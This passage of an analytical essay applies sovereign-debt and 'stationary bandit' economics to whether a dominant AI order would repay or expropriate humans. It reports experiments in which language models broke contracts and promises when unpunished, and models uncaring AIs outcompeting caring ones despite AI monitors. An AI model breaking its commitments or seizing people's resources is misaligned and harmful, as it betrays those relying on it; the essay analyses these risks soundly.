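Hanson, like Salib and Goldstein, hopes that institutions might protect humans instead. Mohseni replies that a law needs an enforcer if it is to bind the AI after humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the law protects humans only if that AI cares about them. Assadi would answer that AIs would enforce the law to protect their own property. Mohseni's model largely leaves this possibility out because most of its results treat AIs as a single party.

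### A debtor that pays because it values paying

An AI could still pay because it wants to, either out of concern for its creditors or because it values keeping its word. The second motive adds a term to the repayment condition. Let h be how much the debtor would dislike breaking its promise. It pays if

S < h + L₀ + dL₁ + d²L₂ + …

If every L is zero, the AI pays as long as h is larger than what it would save by defaulting. Suppose h is 10 and the AI has promised humans 5 percent of all resources. In Mohseni's units, defaulting would save the AI 5 at a capability of 100, so it pays. At a capability of 1,000, defaulting would save it 50, so it defaults. An AI that refused to break a promise regardless of the savings would pay in both cases.

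Payment would then depend largely on whose promises the AI treated as binding. Shareholders' claims come from companies that humans founded, and pensions from laws that humans passed, so an AI could keep every promise it had made itself and still pay neither. It might also keep the letter of a promise to shareholders but dilute their shares.

Competition could also remove AIs that value paying. Mohseni models a population in which caring AIs leave humans a share of their resources, uncaring AIs keep everything, and an AI multiplies faster the more it keeps. Suppose caring AIs give up 5 percent. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 20 percent of their resources, uncaring AIs lose 10 percent on average and die out. If monitors catch only one in five, uncaring AIs lose 4 percent and spread. When the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, there are fewer honest monitors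 as the uncaring share grows. With the first set of numbers, uncaring AIs take over once they make up more than half of the population.

### Whether today's models keep costly promises

Recent experiments give some idea of how language models behave when nobody can punish them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11-week catering contracts in which payments and deliveries alternated. Each model played the customer under 180 contracts, and a program played the caterer, keeping to the contract unless the customer cheated. The last payment came after the last delivery, when the caterer could no longer retaliate.

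OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract without provocation in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the final payment. It ended up only about 6 percent better off than a customer that always paid. Models also cheated as caterers, from 16 percent of games for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 42 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Difficulty does not explain the result, because they broke easy contracts about as readily as difficult ones.

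However, the researchers told the models to maximise their own payoff. Violations fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of games when the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again. The high rates may therefore reflect obedience to the instructions as much as a lack of honour.

The same caution applies to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models in one-off games with no penalty for breaking a promise. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of cases on average, ranging from 29 percent for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could profit by breaking its promise at the group's expense, it did so 38 percent of the time. But the researchers had assigned the promises rather than letting the models choose them.

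A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let groups of five models make their own promises over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but broke 62 percent of its promises in a game where somebody had to volunteer to give up some reward. Some broken promises did no harm. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick nearly always broke its word in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but it did so by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one, which saved everyone money.

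A dominant AI order would no longer take instructions from its human creditors, so their claims would depend on the values its training had left it with. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be more prosocial or more antisocial, and finds that the training seems to change how much they give away even when the recipient cannot repay them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals. They expect this training to fail once an AI becomes superintelligent, a prediction that experiments on today's models cannot test.

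## The view that a stronger party still limits what it takes

An AI that felt no duty to repay humans might still leave them something, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) makes this argument while granting most of what pessimists assume. Thompson's AI is far more capable than people, gives their welfare no weight and wants as many resources as it can get. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson examines four settings to find when the AI would take all of it.

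### Sanctions and rivals

In the first setting, humans can still punish theft. They might fine the AI, limit its electricity or computing power, or keep its security deposit. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. As with Bulow and Rogoff's creditors, the threat works only if carrying it out would hurt humans less than tolerating the theft. Thompson points out that humans might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. By the same reasoning, humans might never respond to an AI that slightly underpaid millions of shareholders.

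In the second setting, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their mining capacity to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only as much as people will tolerate without leaving. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It limits the AI only if people can get away and a rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. The local AI never pays for zinc in this setting, because taking a moderate amount is always more profitable than paying.

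Thompson does not discuss financial claims, but the threat of leaving seems to protect only what people can take with them. A miner can move to another AI's territory and work there, but her shares in the first AI's factories would still be worth only what that AI chose to pay on them.

### A ruler with a lasting stake in human output

In the third setting, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. If it seizes everything, it gets S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people produce less when they expect to lose it all. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year. With d as the discount factor, it prefers to tax if

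T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The AI will tax if d is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If d is 0.95, taxing is worth 600 to the AI and stealing is worth 195, so it taxes. If d is 0.60, taxing is worth 75 and stealing is worth 107.5, so it steals.

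The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) applies this logic to human rulers. Olson describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also suppressed roaming bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, but a "stationary bandit" with a monopoly on theft can get more by taxing people, keeping order and paying for other things that raise their output. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Such a ruler still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further rise would bring in less money.

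Armed groups in eastern Congo have behaved much as Olson would predict. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) found that when demand rose for coltan, a mineral too bulky to hide from a tax collector, these groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and provided protection.

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when rebels lost their tax income. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR rebels out of villages they had been taxing, but many of the fighters survived in the nearby forest and began to rob the same villagers. In each targeted village, the yearly risk of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 and of rape by 18, and the raids continued for four to five years. The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were based and used informants to find valuables, so they seem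 to have wanted money rather than revenge or territory.

The Congolese evidence suggests that rival AIs could make humans safer or less safe. Rivals would give people somewhere to flee, but an AI that expected another to conquer its territory next year would have little reason to leave them anything. Olson similarly notes that rulers become more like roving bandits when war makes their borders uncertain.

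Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose building AIs that care only about the short term, which on this view could backfire by encouraging them to plunder. But a long-lived AI would not necessarily be patient. If the AI in the example saw a 30 percent chance each year of losing control of humans, or of no longer needing zinc, its effective discount factor would be at most 0.70 and it would steal. It would also steal if it could invest the proceeds at a 50 percent annual return, because a unit of zinc next year would then be worth only 0.67 units today.

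Olson argues that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by repudiating his debts, printing money and seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield. If a mill is worth 100 and pays 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years would collect only 40 by leaving it alone, so he takes it. A ruler who expects to last twenty years would collect 160, so he leaves it with its owner.

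A ruler can promise to respect property and contracts, and Thompson suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share so that people would produce more. Olson thinks nobody can fully believe an autocrat's promise, because no judge can overrule him. He finds no example in history of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. To be believed, an AI would need a way to bind itself that those rulers lacked.

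Rulers may also want something other than revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that Stalin and Mao behaved like the profit-maximising ruler in much of Olson's argument. An AI that feared a human revolt might likewise keep people poor, even if it got less zinc as a result.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last setting, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same humans. It therefore gains nothing by leaving people enough to produce next year. If people build up a large stock of zinc, the AI will steal all of it, so they mine only what they need for themselves and offer to mine more if the AI pays first.

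The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so it must either pay humans in advance or ignore them. Suppose the zinc would be worth 20 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and the AI could gain 15 by spending its effort elsewhere. Because the AI must wait for delivery, the 20 is multiplied by d, so it pays if d is at least 0.75. Humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

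Humans seem to do better in this setting than under a patient monopolist, because the AI pays for their zinc instead of taxing it, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest of the four. This depends on the AI being unable to force them to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately, as a version of the monopoly case, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output. The people would still be slaves, but the AI would have a reason to avoid pointless cruelty.

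The idea of payment in advance comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of typically 70 or 80 people travelled inland to buy ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns, and could rob an unprotected village and escape to the coast. Villagers responded by leaving the rubber and wax in the forest until a trader had paid for them. The villagers asked for goods such as alcohol and tobacco, which they could consume before anyone could take them back. Traders sometimes waited years for delivery.

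A village that had been robbed could not repay its debts, so traders had a reason to protect the villagers who owed them goods. As Leeson puts it, debt turned these villagers from "targets of violence to productive assets". Competition between caravans also helped the villagers. A caravan with no competitors could have paid them barely enough to make their work worthwhile. But one traveller complained that villagers already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

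Credit did much less to protect wealth that villagers already had. When one chief failed to repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats. Villagers could not leave people and livestock in the forest until somebody paid for them. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, and many more after ivory, rubber and wax became important. The evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, but the change is what the theory predicts.

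Communities whose wealth was mostly in slaves and livestock asked caravans for tribute before they would trade. Patient traders paid it, while caravans that had come to plunder refused. The tribute helped make up for what the communities lost to theft.

### Owing and being owed

In Leeson's cases, the weak side owed the strong side. Human claims on AI would reverse this, because a dominant AI order would owe money to shareholders and pensioners who could not make it pay. A strong creditor wants its weak debtors alive and working so that they can repay it, but a strong debtor has no such interest in its weak creditors, and it saves money when a pensioner it owes dies. Neither Thompson nor Leeson draws this contrast, but it follows from how the credit arrangement works.

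Leeson notes that villagers were the creditors in the few earlier credit agreements on record, but does not report whether the traders paid them. In Thompson's model, such creditors have no protection, because a one-time debtor that already has the goods gains nothing by paying for them. Humans who could still work might become debtors instead, by selling their future output and spending the money at once, but a retired shareholder has no future output to sell.

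The monopoly case does not help a retired shareholder much either. This too is an inference, since Thompson's humans all produce zinc. Suppose an AI order collects 30 a year in tax from human workers and pays 5 a year to retired shareholders. If it cancels the shares, it gains unless the workers cut production enough to reduce tax revenue by at least 5. They might do so if they were working partly to save for their own old age. Olson argues that people who fear confiscation invest less, which gives a patient ruler a reason to respect savings. But an AI order that built its own factories would have little use for human savings, and it could keep people working by paying them immediately in food and medicine.

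Stalin's Soviet Union suggests that a ruler can confiscate old wealth and still get people to work. According to Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson Is Now Online*, Olson later explained how Stalin seized land and almost all capital and kept basic wages low, but took relatively little of what people earned from extra work. People worked more, both because they were too poor to take as much leisure and because they kept much of the reward for extra effort. A ruler who can do this may even increase output for a time by confiscating wealth.

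The table shows how changes of this kind affect the choice between taxing and stealing.

| Situation | S | T | s | Lowest d at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Humans have more savings to seize | 400 | 30 | 5 | 0.94 |
| People keep working hard after a confiscation | 100 | 30 | 25 | 0.93 |
| The AI can make better use of the land itself | 100 | 30 | 50 | None |

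Large savings make people a more tempting target without making their future work more valuable. The table also includes only two options for the AI, taking everything or taxing. An AI that could seize savings and still tax wages would have even less reason to spare the savings.

### Whether human output stays worth having

Thompson concludes that an AI would confiscate everything only if humans cannot punish it, they cannot escape and the AI is impatient. The table's last row is an exception, because the AI gets 30 a year by taxing human miners but could get 50 by removing them and using the land itself. Patience makes confiscation more attractive here, because the AI expects to collect the extra 20 for many years.

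Thompson rules this case out by assuming that the AI would always get more each year from taxing people than it could get after robbing them. Thompson's reason is comparative advantage, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of the tax lawyer. The AI might leave the mining to humans and use its computing power to design nanomachines.

Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people's work is worth more than the resources they use. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners would have produced. Salib and Goldstein concede much the same about an AI short of energy. Thompson's result therefore depends on how much land and energy humans use as well as how busy the AI is.

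Competition between AIs would not solve the problem. Mohseni finds that AIs bidding for human partners would pay at most what those partners added to production, which falls to zero once AIs are fully independent.

Thompson says little about an AI that needs nothing from humans, except that it would have little reason to steal from them and might harm them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. Humans could then offer to pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that had everything it needed.

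## Can a defaulter do without its creditors?

A country that defaults keeps the money it would have paid and can save it for its next bad year. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, argue that a small country can have more to spend this way than if it had paid. Eaton and Gersovitz's ceiling on debt would then fall to zero. Lenders could not rely on a country's fear of losing credit and would need direct sanctions instead.

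### Defaulting when the debt is at its peak

A hypothetical country earns 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones, and each is equally likely, whatever happened the year before. The country pays its lenders 20 in every good year and they pay it 20 in every bad one, so it always has 100 to spend and the lenders break even on average. Then, in a good year, it refuses to pay the 20 it owes, and the lenders cut it off forever.

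The country goes to an insurer that never lent to it. It pays 19.05 now, and the insurer promises to pay 40 next year if the year is bad and nothing if it is good. The price is fair because the average payout is 20, and 19.05 grows to 20 in a year at 5 percent interest. The country buys the same policy every year. The table shows four years, starting with the year of the default.

| Year | Income | Spending if it had kept paying | Insurance payout after default | Premium for next year | Spending after default |
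|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 120 | 100 | 0 | 19.05 | 100.95 |
| 2 (bad) | 80 | 100 | 40 | 19.05 | 100.95 |
| 3 (bad) | 80 | 100 | 40 | 19.05 | 100.95 |
| 4 (good) | 120 | 100 | 0 | 19.05 | 100.95 |

The default leaves the country with 0.95 more to spend in every year, good or bad. At 5 percent interest, that extra spending is worth a total of 20 in the first year, the amount of the debt it didn't pay. The country never needs to borrow again, so losing the right to borrow does it no harm.

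The old lenders have little reason to expect everyone else to refuse the country's business too. Bulow and Rogoff point out that it is hard to see why any institution, except perhaps the angry banks that lost money, would turn away a customer who pays cash in advance.

The timing of a default matters when debts rise and fall. A country that defaults on a debt of 10 when it was about to borrow 30 more keeps too little to replace the loans it loses. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2017), in *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks*, show how to find the right moment to default when the future is certain. Let b be the largest debt the country will owe from now on, with later debts discounted to today at the interest rate. With an extra b in hand, it could carry out all its spending plans without ever being in debt. When today's debt equals b, the country can get that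 extra b by defaulting, because it can then spend the money it had planned to use for repayments.

Lenders who foresee this will not let the debt reach 20. But if they stop at 10, the debt peaks at 10 and the country defaults there. The same is true of 5 or 1, so they lend nothing.

Bloise and colleagues assume only that the country prefers more consumption to less, so the argument holds however patient the country is and however much it dislikes bad years. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, lenders can lend more to a more patient country, but patience does not protect them if the country can save.

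Debt crises tend to come when countries are doing badly. In their World Economic Forum article, Bulow and Rogoff note that a debtor concerned only with its reputation would instead default in good times, because that is when its payments fall due. Research cited in *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (Bolton, Gulati and Panizza, 2022) finds that fast-growing countries save abroad but also tend to pay down their foreign public debt. So something other than the need for future loans probably makes countries pay. Bulow and Rogoff think it is ultimately the law, but the evidence would also fit a government that feared the damage default would do at home.

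### An insurer that keeps the premium

After a bad year, the insurer in the example owes 40. It only breaks even on its policies, so it would lose nothing by keeping the last premium and closing the account. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, object that Bulow and Rogoff implicitly assume some outside authority would make the insurer pay. In Kletzer and Wright's own model, nobody can force anyone, including the lenders, to pay.

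A country that has defaulted cannot safely pay an insurer in advance in this model, but it could ask a new lender to go first. Suppose it has defaulted on lender A, and lender B gives it 20 in the next bad year. When a good year comes and the 20 is due, A offers to take the country back as a borrower for a payment of 15. The country accepts and doesn't pay B. B can foresee this, so it never lends. Kletzer and Wright call this kind of punishment "cheat the cheater".

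The country therefore has to return to A, with a payment large enough to give A the whole benefit of resuming their dealings. Even if the country is cut off for only one year, the punishment leaves it as badly off as permanent exclusion would. Permanent exclusion is a weak threat because both sides would gain by calling it off. A has no such reason to give up this punishment, because A collects the payment.

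Philip II of Spain stopped paying his lenders four times in the sixteenth century and still ran up very large debts. Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, attribute his ability to keep borrowing to his Genoese bankers, who lent together and could cut him off together. They find that "cheat the cheater" incentives kept the bankers united, though other kings replaced the lenders they had ruined.

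Kletzer and Wright's reply is less convincing for a modern state. Courts in New York or London can make a bank return a deposit or an insurer pay a claim, even though they can collect very little from a government. A defaulter can therefore save abroad fairly safely unless its old creditors can persuade a court to seize the money. If they can, the country repays because of a direct sanction, as Bulow and Rogoff argued.

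The model also assumes that goods cannot be stored. A country with its own vault could put aside 20 in gold in year 1 and spend it in year 2 without trusting anyone. But it would have no gold left in year 3 and would have to live on 80. A hoard can run out after several bad years in a row, while the insurance in the table covers any number of them.

### Interest rates below the growth rate

The defaulter's gain in the table comes entirely from interest. Suppose that the country's income and all the payments in the example grow at a rate g each year, and that savings earn interest at a rate r. In the first year, defaulting leaves the country better off by

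20 × (r − g)/(1 + r)

and the amount grows with the economy after that. If r is below g, it is a loss.

| Interest rate (r) | Growth rate (g) | First premium | Gain from default in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 19.05 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 3% | 19.62 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 3% | 20.00 | 0 |
| 2% | 3% | 20.20 | −0.20 |

In the last row, savings grow more slowly than the losses they have to cover. The premium costs more than the 20 the country kept by defaulting, so the country does better to repay its lenders.

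In *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) show that debt can survive in these conditions even if a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow. Borrowers in their model can always pay off an old loan by borrowing just enough from a new lender. They never have to repay out of their own income, so they never gain by defaulting. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that such debts are equivalent to a bubble, meaning an asset that people buy only because they expect to sell it to someone else.

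Bloise and Vailakis (2024), in *Sovereign debt crises and low interest rates*, describe interest rates below the growth rate as closer to the historical norm than the exception in a broad range of countries. They also summarise their earlier proof that reputation alone can sustain debt even when borrowers cannot refinance forever, though this result too requires low rates.

But low interest rates make debts more fragile. A country can always reassure its creditors by reducing its debt if interest rates stay above the growth rate in the long run. If they fluctuate around the growth rate instead, paying down debt also means giving up cheap refinancing, so creditors may not be reassured. Bloise and Vailakis show that creditors' fears can then push a country into default when it could otherwise have paid.

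Land poses a puzzle for this reply. If rents grew faster than the interest rate for ever, a single field's future rent would be worth an infinite amount today. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) argues that the price of land would then contain a bubble, allowing borrowers to refinance their debts for ever. In its model, interest rates are lower when people expect little income in old age, because they are more eager to save.

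Low rates don't guarantee that lenders will offer the right amount of credit. *Credit Rationing in Unsecured Debt Markets* (Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis, 2024) finds that the debt limits markets set on their own may not be best for welfare, and that the outcome depends on how defaulters are punished.

### Risks that savings don't cover

A defaulter's savings may also be worth too little in the year it needs them. In Bloise and colleagues' simplest example, a country earns 2 in good years and 0 in bad ones, with equal probability. The only available contract costs nothing to sign, pays the country 1 in a bad year and requires it to pay 1 in a good year, so the country always has 1 to spend. After a default, nobody will let the country sign a contract under which it might owe money, so it has to live on 2 in good years and nothing in bad ones. If its well-being rises with the square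 root of its consumption, it will pay its debts as long as d is above about 0.59.

This example is rather special because the country cannot save at all. A second example adds middling years and lets the country buy two securities. One pays well only in good years, the other pays well only in bad years, and both pay very little in middling years. A country that can borrow protects itself by buying one and selling the other, but a defaulter can only buy, so its savings shrink in every middling year. With d at 0.95 and a middling-year payout of 0.1, a dollar of savings would be worth 29 cents after one such year and about 2 cents after three. A country desperate to avoid even a small drop in consumption would rather pay its debts.

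These examples depend on the country having no good way to save. Bloise and colleagues show that Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion holds again if the country's income has an upper limit and it can always buy a safe bond whose interest rate stays above some positive minimum. Cole and Kehoe's reply, that a default can damage relationships outside lending, does not depend on the country lacking a good way to save.

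### What only humans could supply

These economists don't write about AI, but if their reasoning applies to a dominant AI order, its reason to pay humans depends on how easily it could replace what they supply. Suppose dealing with humans is worth 10 a year to the order. With d at 0.95, it would lose 190 if those dealings ended for ever, starting next year. But if other AIs could supply 9.5 of that 10, it would lose only 0.5 a year, or 9.5 in all, and would have no reason to honour human claims worth more than 9.5. A large volume of trade with humans would not protect their claims if other AIs could supply nearly the same value.

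A single AI that ran the whole economy would not need to trust a bank or an insurer. It could store its own fuel, metals and spare chips, and spread out its data centers so that one accident wouldn't stop them all. Humans therefore couldn't rely on Kletzer and Wright's reply for protection from it.

That reply might still apply to a society of AIs that could not trust one another with their savings. They could not store some of what they traded, such as computing time, which is lost if it isn't used. An AI that lent spare hours in return for hours next month would have to trust the borrower to repay them. A defaulter might then find no safe place for its savings and have to go back to its old creditors. But lender A could make the country come back because A still had something to lend, whereas a retired human shareholder has nothing to offer that would make the AI return.

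AIs might also trust one another more easily than humans do if they could read one another's code as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. That would be very close to Bulow and Rogoff's assumptions that new insurers keep their word and nobody can force the old debtor to pay.

The low-interest reply could also apply to AIs, if their economy grew faster than the interest rate. AIs don't grow old, so they have one less reason to save. But Assadi expects them to fear that better models will replace them, which might make them save much as people do for retirement.

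Even so, refinancing would do little for humans as a group. A debtor that refinances forever pays its old lenders with money from new ones. If all the lenders were human, younger humans would be supporting older ones and the AI order would contribute nothing. If humans stopped lending and tried to live on their claims, the order would have to start paying out of its own output, which would give it the same reason to default as Bulow and Rogoff's country at its peak. Humans could avoid this only if AIs were willing to buy their claims.

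Humans may be most useful to AIs in guarding against risks that AIs could not insure among themselves. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so one fault or attack might disable them all at once. An AI order might therefore pay humans to maintain power stations and factories that people could run by hand. Humans producing 1 percent of the world's output could not replace a loss of 20 percent, but they might be able to restart the machines. The order could also keep its own reserve of older systems built differently. And the people it paid to stand by might keep working for it even if it stopped paying pensioners.

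Prices could show whether humans supply anything that AIs can't get from one another. Suppose AI systems with their own budgets could buy the same backup service from humans or from other AIs. If they consistently paid more for the human version, they would be worse off without access to humans. It would also help to know whether AIs leave large savings with one another, and get them back, when they believe no court or human owner would step in.

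## What default has cost in credit, trade and output

After a default, governments usually borrow less, and their countries trade less and grow more slowly. But only the losses that the default itself causes give a government a reason to pay. Economists have tried for decades to separate these from the losses a country would have suffered even if it had paid.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

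A fall in export prices can empty a government's treasury and shrink the economy at the same time. Suppose cheap copper would have cut a country's output by 5 percent even if the government had paid every creditor. The government defaults, and output falls by 7 percent. Someone comparing the country with others that didn't default would attribute all 7 points to the default, although it caused only 2.

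Fear of default creates the opposite error, understating the cost of default. People who expect a default may stop investing or move their savings abroad months before the government misses a payment. Panizza and colleagues describe research with quarterly data in which output fell before defaults and often began to recover afterwards. If fear of default caused part of the earlier slump, that part is a cost of default too. Looking only at what happened afterwards leaves out this cost and makes default seem beneficial. By the time of the default, though, it may be too late to avoid that cost by paying.

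Bad times don't explain every default. Tomz and Wright examined 175 sovereign borrowers between 1820 and 2005 and found that output was below trend at the start of only 60 percent of defaults. On average it was 1.6 percent below, whereas standard models predict more than 8 percent. Annual figures may hide short, sharp slumps, since a study of 23 defaults with quarterly data found a much stronger link between low output and default. Even so, adjusting estimates of default's cost as if every defaulter was already in deep trouble would go too far.

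Graf von Luckner and Horn found that default is associated with a 53 percent fall in new credit. They compared each lender's loans to a defaulter with the same lender's loans to other countries in the same year, allowing for its usual dealings with each borrower. In the raw data they collected, new lending is about 39 percent higher where a government has defaulted, because a country has to borrow before it can default, so defaulters tend to be countries that borrow a lot.

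### How long lenders stay away

In 1827 Spain tried to list a new bond in London while it was still in default on old ones. The London Stock Exchange then refused to recognise trades in new bonds from any foreign government that had not paid its earlier lenders. Modern lenders have no such rule, and estimates of how long they stop lending to a government after it defaults range from nine months to more than seven years. The estimates differ mostly because they define a return to the market differently.

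A new loan does not necessarily bring a government fresh money. In the 1980s, banks lent troubled debtors billions to pay the interest on earlier loans. Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris (2011) therefore counted a country as back in the market only if it issued a bond or took out a bank loan and its total debt rose. Richmond and Dias were stricter, requiring new lending to exceed everything the country paid its lenders, including interest. In later work with Wang, they required the excess to be more than 1 percent of national income.

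Graf von Luckner and Horn used confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds, covering 120 developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2020. They count a country as back in the credit market when any one private foreign lender increases the amount it has lent. They measure the time this takes from the default, whereas earlier studies typically measured it from the government's settlement with its old creditors.

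| Study | What counts as access | Time shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris | A new bond or bank loan, and a rise in total debt | 4.7 years on average, 2.9 in more recent cases |
| Richmond and Dias | New lending exceeds all payments to lenders | 5.5 years in the 1980s, 4.1 in the 1990s, 2.5 in the 2000s |
| Dias, Richmond and Wang | The same, by more than 1 percent of national income | Half of defaulters still out after seven years |
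| Graf von Luckner and Horn | One lender increases its lending | Median of nine months |

Ecuador's default in 1999 shows why the results differ so much. According to loan records, Ecuador kept borrowing throughout the next six years. In 2003 and 2004 it obtained loans worth close to $100 million from groups of banks led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA. Earlier studies treated it as shut out until 2005 because it repaid foreign lenders more than it borrowed from them during those six years.

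When Graf von Luckner and Horn counted only lenders to whom the country owed nothing, the median time to a new loan rose to 14 months, but almost half of defaulters still found such a lender within a year. Old creditors trying to rescue their own loans therefore do not account for defaulters' quick return to borrowing. More than three quarters of defaulters borrowed again before they had settled with the creditors they had stopped paying. But Guinea, Madagascar and Mauritania, which had borrowed only briefly from private lenders before they defaulted, were shut out for ten years or more.

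After a default, a country may still be able to borrow, but not as it did before. More than half of a defaulter's private creditors never lend to it again, and more than half of defaulters fail to sell an international bond within ten years. New credit falls by about 30 percent immediately and by around 90 percent in the fourth year, and it takes more than a decade to recover fully. The lenders who remain tend to specialize in troubled countries. Brazil defaulted in 1982 and did not attract lenders as cautious as its earlier ones until the early 2000s.

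These are the newest and most detailed estimates, and they make the future-credit explanation look stronger than the median of nine months does. Their main weakness is that a war or a collapse in economic policy could both cause a default and frighten lenders away. Graf von Luckner and Horn can allow for a bad year at a bank, but not for everything that went wrong in the borrowing country that year. Some governments may also have wanted to borrow less.

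Panizza and colleagues conclude that global credit cycles seem much more important for a country's ability to borrow than its history of default. Argentina made great efforts to keep paying its debts in the 1930s, but from the end of the Second World War until the mid-1960s it could hardly borrow abroad, because almost no developing country could. Almost all the countries that defaulted in the 1980s were borrowing again in the 1990s.

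If a country's income swings 10 percent either side of its average, being able to borrow in bad years is worth roughly 0.5 percent of income a year. If losing half its credit for a decade removes half of that benefit, the total loss is 2.5 percent of one year's income. By comparison, a government that owes 40 percent of national income and imposes a 40 percent haircut saves 16 percent of national income. On these assumptions, scarce credit is a weak deterrent to default. It could do far more damage to a government that had large debts falling due and had to cut spending suddenly because nobody would refinance them.

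### The price of a large haircut

Defaulters also pay higher interest on what they do borrow, though earlier studies found that this penalty soon faded. Borensztein and Panizza studied 31 emerging economies between 1997 and 2004. Governments paid about 4 percentage points more than in normal times in the first year after a default ended, and about 2.5 more in the second. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the government in the example had to refinance its remaining debt of 24 at those rates, it would pay about 1.6 in extra interest over two years, a tenth of what it had saved.

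*Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch 2011) argues that these studies found little because they treated all defaults alike, whether a government paid a few months late or wiped out 90 percent of its debt. Cruces and Trebesch calculated creditors' losses in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Half of the losses were either below 23 percent or above 53 percent, so an average across defaulters is not very informative.

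They then followed interest rates in 47 countries from 1993 to 2010, a sample that included 27 restructurings. When they recorded only whether a country had defaulted, they found the usual result, a penalty that disappeared after two years. When they used the size of the haircut, a haircut 22 percentage points larger went with interest rates about 1.5 points higher in the first year and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

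Their most detailed model allows for the country's debts, credit rating and political risks. Its estimates for the first three years are too imprecise to distinguish the effects of large haircuts from those of small ones, but its later estimates show a clear difference. The table applies those later estimates to four sizes of haircut.

| Haircut | Extra interest in years 4–5 (percentage points) | Extra interest in years 6–7 (percentage points) |
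|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 3.1 |

A country with a typical haircut of about 40 percent pays almost no penalty after four years, so default looks cheap on average. Countries that imposed small losses on creditors paid less than the model would otherwise predict. Perhaps they were healthier to begin with, or had become safer borrowers because they owed less.

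Countries that impose larger haircuts on their creditors also tend to be shut out of foreign borrowing for longer. Cruces and Trebesch studied 67 restructurings that ended a default for good. Countries took 2.3 years on average to borrow abroad again after haircuts below 30 percent, and 6.1 years after larger ones. When creditors had lost more than 60 percent, over half of the countries were still shut out ten years later.

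Cruces and Trebesch warn against reading this as lenders punishing the worst offenders. The countries that imposed the largest losses may have been in the worst condition, and lenders would have avoided them anyway. Cruces and Trebesch control for many measurable differences between countries but say they cannot be sure whether they have found punishment, lost reputation or neither.

Lenders have done well out of sovereign debt despite all these defaults. *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022) compiles 266,000 monthly prices from 1815 to 2016 for foreign-currency government bonds traded in London or New York. After inflation and all losses from defaults and wars, investors earned an average of more than 6 percent a year, 3 to 4 percentage points more than they would have earned on American or British government bonds.

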